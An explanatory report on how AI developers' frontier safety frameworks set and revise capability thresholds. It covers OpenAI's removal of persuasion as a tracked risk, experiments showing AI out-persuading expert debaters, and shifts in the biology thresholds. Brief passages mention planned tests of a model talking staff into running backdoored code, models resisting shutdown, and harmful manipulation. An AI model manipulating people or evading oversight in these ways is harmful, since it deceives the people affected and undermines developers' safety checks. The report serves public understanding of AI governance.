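# How AI developers have loosened the capability limits in their safety frameworks, and tied them to what competitors do

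## What a frontier safety framework is and how its thresholds work

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other policies.

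The promises in a frontier safety framework are conditional. The developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which it becomes serious (the threshold). It then tests new models for that ability and commits in advance to a response if a model has it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, has described such promises as if-then commitments. They let a company decide what evidence would make it act, and how, without having to judge today whether a future model would be safe. They also limit expensive precautions to the models capable enough to need them. The drawback is that the developer can rewrite any part of the promise (the danger, the threshold, the test or the response) before a model triggers it.

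Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish such frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

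*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how the frameworks have changed, counts twelve developers that have published one. The Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024. Seven more developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and, in draft, xAI) published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit, which was the Seoul signatories' deadline. The frameworks have since gained some legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one.

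### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers duties for the developer once a model reaches it. OpenAI has a High threshold for models that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for models that open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, real help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use tools to complete all the engineering or synthesis work for a biological threat without human help. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attack operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and building working attacks on them,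 all without human involvement.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse requests for pathogen recipes, monitoring users, restricting access to vetted customers, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anthropic has grouped such measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic (2026) says that under the October 2024 version of its policy, a model that reached certain thresholds needed the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both.

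Residual risk is the danger that remains with safeguards in place. Suppose a filter stops nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, but a patient attacker who keeps rephrasing a request can still get past it once in several thousand attempts. The residual risk is the chance that someone does so, gets usable help and causes harm with it. No safeguard brings this risk to zero, so releasing a model above a threshold always means accepting some of it.

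Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what the world already faces. If a rival has put a free model online that gives the same laboratory advice, a new model of equal skill adds little risk, even if the advice is dangerous. Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot bring a model back under the threshold. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other developers' models already in use, and this baseline changes as developers release new models.

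### One model's path through OpenAI's procedure

If OpenAI trained a model that was unusually good at laboratory biology and wanted to sell access to it, the company's 2025 framework would cover the model, because it applies to every frontier model meant for outside release. The framework also covers powerful agents that only staff will use, and older models whose conditions of use change a great deal, for instance because OpenAI plans to release their weights.

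OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The biology tests cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory work. OpenAI has chosen in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. It treats even a thorough test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

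If the model scores above the mark, staff put the results and any caveats into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which can involve human experts trying to extract dangerous help, laboratory studies, or an assessment by outsiders. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. There is a fair argument for this latitude, since automated tests measure proxies and a strict cut-off would clear a dangerous model that fell a point short. But it also lets the group explain away a score that looks bad.

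After a deep dive, the SAG finds that the imaginary model is High in biology. Staff then work out how someone could use the product to cause severe harm, match safeguards to each route, and decide how to test each safeguard and how well it must perform. OpenAI used to re-run the capability tests on the safeguarded model instead, an approach it now calls flawed. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which covers the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard, the residual risk and the known gaps in the analysis.

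The SAG must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It weighs the model's capability, the threat, the strength of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It may recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower access. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

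OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, which under the framework has no "ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the imaginary model goes on sale, OpenAI publishes its test results, its reasons for the release and a description of the safeguards, redacted where it thinks necessary.

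Crossing a threshold starts a procedure that ends in an executive's judgement. OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", and no outsider has to agree with that judgement. The company commits to independent testing of a model's abilities only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The only formal check on the chief executive is the board's power to reverse a decision, which directors can choose not to use.

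At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards earlier, while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. It also commits to halting further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. This part of the framework was hypothetical until the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on a coming model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* recounts. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, only that it could not rule this out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was following the precautionary approach it had taken to biology in 2025. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did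 meet the threshold, the first it had placed at that level, and needed stronger safeguards. The episode is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even before the tests are conclusive.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls for each stage of a model's life cycle, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. This newer description gives more attention to what can go wrong early than the example of the imaginary model, which faced its main check just before it went on sale.

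### Why a threshold is not a ban

In OpenAI's Beta framework, the entries on biology and persuasion described rising levels of ability. They did not by themselves prohibit models that could help with bioweapons or were too persuasive. A general rule, the same for every category, tied release to the level that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a model with a dangerous underlying ability if it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The 2025 framework has the same structure. The imaginary model was High in biology, and that rating alone did not prevent its release.

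A company can loosen its framework by changing the general rule, which affects every danger on the list at once. It can also redraw a threshold or take a danger off the list, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025. The rule then covers less, even though its wording has not changed. Public descriptions of a framework are slow to reflect such changes. Almost sixteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Help Net Security still listed it among the areas the framework covers.

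OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents. OpenAI commits to reviewing its own at least once a year. The SAG recommends changes and leadership decides on them, as with releases, so the people the rules constrain can change them, subject to the board. California's law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

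Some revisions follow from experience with the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months in the new version of the policy, reasoning that rushing makes the tests worse. Other revisions add checks, such as Anthropic's April 2026 change giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the company's directors, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

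### The versions so far

The table gives the versions that five developers have published, with the dates that Zhu records.

| Developer | Document | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
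| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023); 2 (15 April 2025) |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; Advanced AI Scaling Framework from version 2 | 1.1 (3 February 2025); 2 (7 April 2026) |
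| xAI | Risk Management Framework; Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework from December 2025 | Drafts (10 and 20 February 2025); 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 |

Version numbers roughly indicate how much a framework has changed. Anthropic's 3.0 was a complete rewrite, while 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders its security standard had to guard against. Minor versions can still change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text without changing the version number, most of them with trivial corrections.

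OpenAI's main framework is now the oldest of the five current texts. When the company published version 2, the current text, in April 2025, it said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it placed Astra at Critical. It does not appear to have published a successor to version 2.

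## How persuasion was taken off OpenAI's list of tracked dangers

OpenAI's first list of dangers, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), had four entries: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework defined persuasion as the risk of a model convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion.

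A face-to-face conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast takes a lot of human work, and the worry was largely that a model could produce material of the same quality for almost nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written on Twitter that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder.

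### The four persuasion levels

The Beta framework graded persuasion by comparing a model's output with what people can do.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams, much like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
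| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent. It also left a very wide gap between Medium, which meant being as persuasive as a random stranger, and High, which meant being as persuasive as someone who can sway a whole country.

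OpenAI sketched some example tests, with placeholders where the results would go. One would check whether a model's political articles shifted readers' beliefs more than articles by people. Others would use long conversations with a digital "friend", appeals for charitable donations and phishing emails. Another would check whether a model could talk OpenAI's own employees into running code with a hidden backdoor.

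Persuasion was also the subject of one of the document's two worked scenarios, in which a newly trained model scores High on persuasion. OpenAI delays the release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium, and it protects the model's weights from likely thieves, including foreign disinformation groups. If a qualified outside auditor is available, the auditor confirms the result.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 Medium for persuasion in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and later gave o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 the same rating. The Beta version of its safety framework allowed the release of models rated Medium, so, going by the published ratings, persuasion never held up a release. It was still GPT-4o's highest-rated danger, as OpenAI rated the model Low on the other three.

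### The removal in April 2025

Version 2 of the framework has no persuasion category. OpenAI explained why in one paragraph, saying that its other policies already dealt with political manipulation, that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion.

The same revision created a second, weaker list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing better tests for them. The revision moved nuclear and radiological risk to this list but not persuasion. Parts of the old persuasion category still appear there. Social engineering is listed under long-range autonomy, as something a model might do during a cyberattack, and deception is listed under the undermining of safeguards.

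### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It says Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. It has not said which of them persuasion fails.

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if there is an identifiable causal path from the AI system to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, since a model could talk an engineer into opening up a power company's network, defraud people on an enormous scale, or help bring to power a party that then starts a war. The path to war is long and involves many other causes, but OpenAI requires only that the path be identifiable.

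Persuasion could fail on measurement, because OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for the severe harm itself. Researchers can measure persuasion quite well by asking people for their views before and after a conversation, but it is hard to get from a change of a few points in opinion to an estimate of the chance of a disaster. Biology tests are proxies too, but a model that can fix a failed laboratory procedure is giving the kind of help an attacker would need.

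Persuasion could also fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Much of what people fear from persuasive AI would not meet it. A manipulated election, for example, can harm a country for years without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss. Large-scale fraud might reach the financial threshold, though OpenAI does not say whether many small losses can be added together to count as one severe harm. OpenAI's explanation suggests that severity was the reason for the change, because it mentions the definition of severe harm in the same sentence that rules persuasion out. But the definition cannot explain the whole change. The Beta framework included persuasion even though it had the same financial threshold and an only somewhat looser standard for physical harm, the severe harm or death of "many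 individuals".

OpenAI counts a harm as net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed, but a small group could not have held a million well-informed individual conversations in 2021. Persuasion should therefore meet this criterion, because the definition includes scale and cost, and low cost was OpenAI's original reason for tracking persuasion.

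The remaining criterion is that the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Persuasion usually works slowly, and opponents, journalists and voters can answer it. But an employee persuaded to give away a password does immediate damage, and a country cannot easily rerun an election once the winner is in office. OpenAI could still reasonably treat the password case as a cybersecurity problem, and most other cases leave some time to respond.

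Persuasion therefore looks weakest on severity and speed, and it is also doubtful on measurement. A capability has to meet all five criteria to be tracked, so the removal is defensible on OpenAI's own terms. But OpenAI wrote those terms in the same revision that removed the category. It could have defined severe harm to include damage to democratic institutions, the danger it had given as its reason for the High level.

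### What took the category's place

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the same measures. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, and pointed to its support for state bills on labelling AI content and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from.

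Some of this may do more practical good than a threshold would. People can run an influence operation with a model well below High, and an investigator who closes their accounts stops actual harm. But investigations begin after release, and usage policies bind customers more than OpenAI. The company gave up the threshold, the commitment to test for it and the condition on release. If a future model were far more persuasive than any human, the Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to find this out before selling it. The public also lost the ratings, because OpenAI commits to publishing capability results only for the categories it tracks.

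Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered reactions for Fortune the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the company had ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her complaint is about the severity criterion, which measures harm in casualties and dollars regardless of who is vulnerable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled by a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models seemed to be getting closer to posing it.

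An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He also said that persuasion is hard to test before release, and that it is vaguer and less clearly harmful than a biological or cyber attack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found, for instance, that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories.

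These are good reasons not to attach a strict release rule to a persuasion score, but weaker reasons to drop persuasion from the framework, because OpenAI had just created the Research Categories for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. OpenAI has not explained why it did not make persuasion one of them.

### Developers and regulators that moved the other way

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google then releases the model only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk on the basis of a safety case (a structured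 argument that the safeguards are good enough).

Google has the three things that OpenAI gave up, though in a tentative form. It still labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. It does not list the high-stakes contexts or attach a number to "substantially". The April 2026 revision tightened one point by raising the recommended protection for the weights of a model that reaches this level to a standard meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google did not go further because it thinks that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Much the same features count against persuasion under OpenAI's criteria, but Google used them to decide how strong the protection should be and kept manipulation on its list.

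Google has also built a new set of evaluations involving human participants, a representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers record what participants think, randomly assign them to an AI system or a comparison without AI, and then measure their new attitudes and their behaviour. Some of the AI conditions explicitly steer the participant and others do not. The researchers examine both how readily a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works.

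Anthropic now also assesses harmful manipulation, but under its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its main policy. It published the framework in December 2025 to meet the requirements of California's law, and said then that it covered cyber offence, the four weapons risks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic has since added harmful manipulation to the risks listed for the framework on its voluntary commitments page. The thresholds it lists there from its Responsible Scaling Policy do not include manipulation.

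European regulators went further than any of the companies. In April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn also reported, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the EU code of practice made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But the final code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluation group METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

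The code can include manipulation because it defines harm more broadly. In METR's version, a systemic risk could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. Because OpenAI has signed the code, it has a duty to assess manipulation in Europe, even though its Preparedness Framework no longer mentions a threshold for it.

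### What the experiments have found

The most thorough test of AI's persuasive ability so far came more than a year after OpenAI dropped the category. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

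In the main design, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers used six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the AI persuaders, and prompted them to use information in their arguments.

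The human opponents, who included four world champion debaters, voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
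| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader had an individual estimate above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

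AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. This fits a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, described in the March 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which factual richness mattered more than model size or personal tailoring. However, the paper also cites a 2024 study that found a clear benefit from tailoring.

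The last experiment measured donations, because people can change their answers in a survey without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

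When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. These results give some support to the view that harm from persuasion is remediable, but they are less reassuring about elections, where a campaign needs people to stay persuaded only until they vote.

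Another reason for caution is that the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, which a campaign would struggle to arrange with millions of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They add that research has not so far found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, which casts doubt on OpenAI's hope that provenance standards will help.

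### Would these models have reached the old High level?

These results go well beyond OpenAI's description of Medium, which was based on a conversation with a randomly chosen person. The AI systems moved opinion nearly three times as far as random online workers did. The donation result also exceeds OpenAI's example of a Medium model, whose appeals raised no more money than human ones.

High is harder to judge, because it depends on what OpenAI meant by a country-wide change agent. If it meant someone who argues as well as a very gifted national campaigner, then beating world champion debaters and professional canvassers is strong evidence that models have reached that level. This reading fits the Beta framework best, since OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the quality of the content a model could mass-produce and assumed that the low cost of producing it would let it reach enough people.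 If OpenAI meant someone who actually changes a country's mind, the experiments don't show that models can do this. A national leader has an audience, a reputation and years of repetition, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested a single short conversation whose effect mostly wore off.

The evidence makes a High rating plausible but does not prove it, and the average across six models does not settle the rating of any one OpenAI model. The results are far from Critical, because a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would not leave about half of its opponents unconvinced.

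## Where the biology threshold lies, and what expert-level virology has to do with it

OpenAI took persuasion off its list but kept biological and chemical weapons, and changed what a model must be able to do to reach each level. Anthropic has reworded its own thresholds for these weapons several times. Some of the changes only make the wording clearer, but others raise the threshold, which loosens the rule because a model has to be more dangerous before the company's duties begin.

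### OpenAI's levels in 2023 and 2025

In the Beta framework, OpenAI graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category. It rated a model Low if the model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. The table shows how OpenAI classed more dangerous abilities in the Beta framework and in version 2.

| What the model makes possible | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Change |
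|---|---|---|---|
| An expert gets meaningful help with a known threat | Medium | No level | Level removed |
| Someone with basic training in the field can make a known threat | High | High, measured against the tools of 2021 | Clearer |
| An expert can develop a new threat, even a weak one | High | No level | Threshold rose |
| Someone with no training can make a known threat | Critical | High | Threshold rose |
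| An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical | Same |
| The model can do all the engineering or synthesis itself | Critical for any CBRN threat | Critical for biological threats only | Narrower |

In 2023 OpenAI rated even a weak new threat High because it saw such a threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones, for which vaccines and other defences would be poor or missing. It now counts a new threat only if it is highly dangerous, and rates it Critical. This fits OpenAI's new distinction between High and Critical, but it means that weaker new threats no longer serve as an early warning.

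The other rise in the threshold concerns people with no training. OpenAI used to class the ability to guide anyone through making a known weapon as Critical, and now classes it as High. The company promises to halt development only at Critical, though a model rated High would still need strong safeguards before release.

Dropping the Medium level mattered less. OpenAI said its Low and Medium levels had played no operational part in its work. But the public could see from a Medium rating that a model had begun to help experts, and no current level shows that.

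The fixed baseline is an improvement because the Beta version compared models with "existing resources" without giving a date, so the comparison could have changed as AI tools became common. OpenAI also prioritized biology tests over chemistry tests, because biological threats can be more severe, and used the biology results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that is unusually skilled in chemistry but ordinary in biology could therefore, in principle, stay below the threshold.

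### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, and they no longer have a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI argued that a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. If a model could give meaningful help, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

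These reasons fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no fissile material. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear harm to be far more severe. It does not explain why help with a radiological weapon would be too hard to measure.

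Anthropic dropped both dangers from its main policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company did not explain why. They suggest it may have concluded that these weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy is meant for. Anthropic's compliance framework for California already covered these weapons, so the company may still be assessing the risk under that framework.

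### Anthropic's thresholds from version 2.0 to version 3.3

Anthropic has one threshold for people with little training and, since 2025, another for much more capable groups.

| Version | People with basic technical backgrounds | More capable groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Help with making or using CBRN weapons | No threshold | Starting point |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Substantially better weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes | Threshold added |
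| 3.0, February 2026 | Significant help with making and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make novel weapons | Fewer weapons, smaller groups |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Same | A substitute for scarce specialists, letting a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon | Clearer, but more help required |

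The first threshold has barely changed. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of version 2.0, set it at meaningful assistance to someone without advanced training, which is close to OpenAI's High threshold. Version 3.0 limited it to chemical and biological weapons and specified that these must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The threshold for more capable groups has changed three times. Anthropic first left it undefined because it seemed too far beyond the systems of 2023. Anthropic then defined it in version 2.1, which tightened the policy, but set it high. According to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), part of the definition was raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. A model could therefore give a government substantial help without reaching the threshold. Anthropic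 found that Claude Opus 4.5 did not reach it.

The threshold in version 3.0 applied to teams instead of states. This lowered it in one respect, because a team starts with fewer resources, but a new requirement that the weapon be novel raised it in another. Substantial help to a government producing known agents would have met the threshold in version 2.1, but version 3.0 had no separate threshold for it.

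The May 2026 rewording is the most exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if this team could use it to do everything from designing a novel agent to spreading it, when with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

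Anthropic said the new text more closely matches the threat the company is concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The text is clearer, since it now specifies who is in the team, what help the team lacks and which year to compare with. But it also raises the amount of help a model must provide to reach the threshold, because replacing a specialist across a whole project is harder than helping a team that already has experts.

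### Uplift and its baseline

All these thresholds, apart from OpenAI's provision for a model that does the work itself, concern what people can do with a model's help. Researchers call the difference the model makes *uplift*. One way to express it is as a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success without it

If 2 novices in 100 can complete a task unaided and 6 in 100 can do it with a model, the uplift is threefold, or four percentage points. The percentage-point figure matters because tripling a very small chance may still leave it very small. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quantifies the uplift it has in mind. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic, in its threshold for people with basic backgrounds, refers to "significant" help.

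The result also depends on which tools people are assumed to have without the model. Suppose 10 novices in 1,000 could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 30 with today's internet and rival chatbots, and 36 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 3.6 when measured against the 2021 tools, but only 1.2 against today's alternatives. A company could therefore put the model above its threshold using the first baseline and below it using the second, even though 36 novices in 1,000 could complete the task with the model in both cases.

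The 2021 baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do. The present-day baseline shows what withholding this one model would achieve, which is useful to a company deciding whether to release it. But the present-day baseline has a serious flaw as a threshold, because it can miss a large increase that builds up over several models. If seven models in a row each raised the number of successful novices by a fifth, that number would more than triple, yet each model would look like only a small change from the one before.

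OpenAI's 2021 baseline for High and Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons avoid this problem, but Anthropic states no baseline year for non-novel weapons. A fixed year has its own disadvantages. Once several companies have passed the threshold, nearly every new model of similar strength will pass it too, so the rating no longer distinguishes between them. It also becomes harder to find test subjects who will work as people did before chatbots.

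### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which soon became a standard measure of how much models know about practical laboratory work. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require interpreting an image.

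*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged only 22.2 percent, partly because the marking was strict. In the original 2025 study, the best model outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

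Later models have continued to do well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places its model among the highest performers, but only on the 107 questions without images, so its result cannot be compared with scores on the whole test.

Beating virologists on this test does not by itself cross any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds. The test shows that a model can answer a well-posed question from a specialist. A novice would have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise a mistaken answer and carry out the advice by hand. Making a weapon also involves getting materials, producing enough of the agent and spreading it. A model could therefore be better than most virologists at one part of this work and still leave a novice unable to finish.

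The score does matter as a warning, because a model that could not answer such questions would be unlikely to help anyone through the harder parts of the work.

### Novices answering questions with AI

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift directly, but only on computer-based tasks. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. For some, the novices had only ordinary internet access, and for others they could also use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

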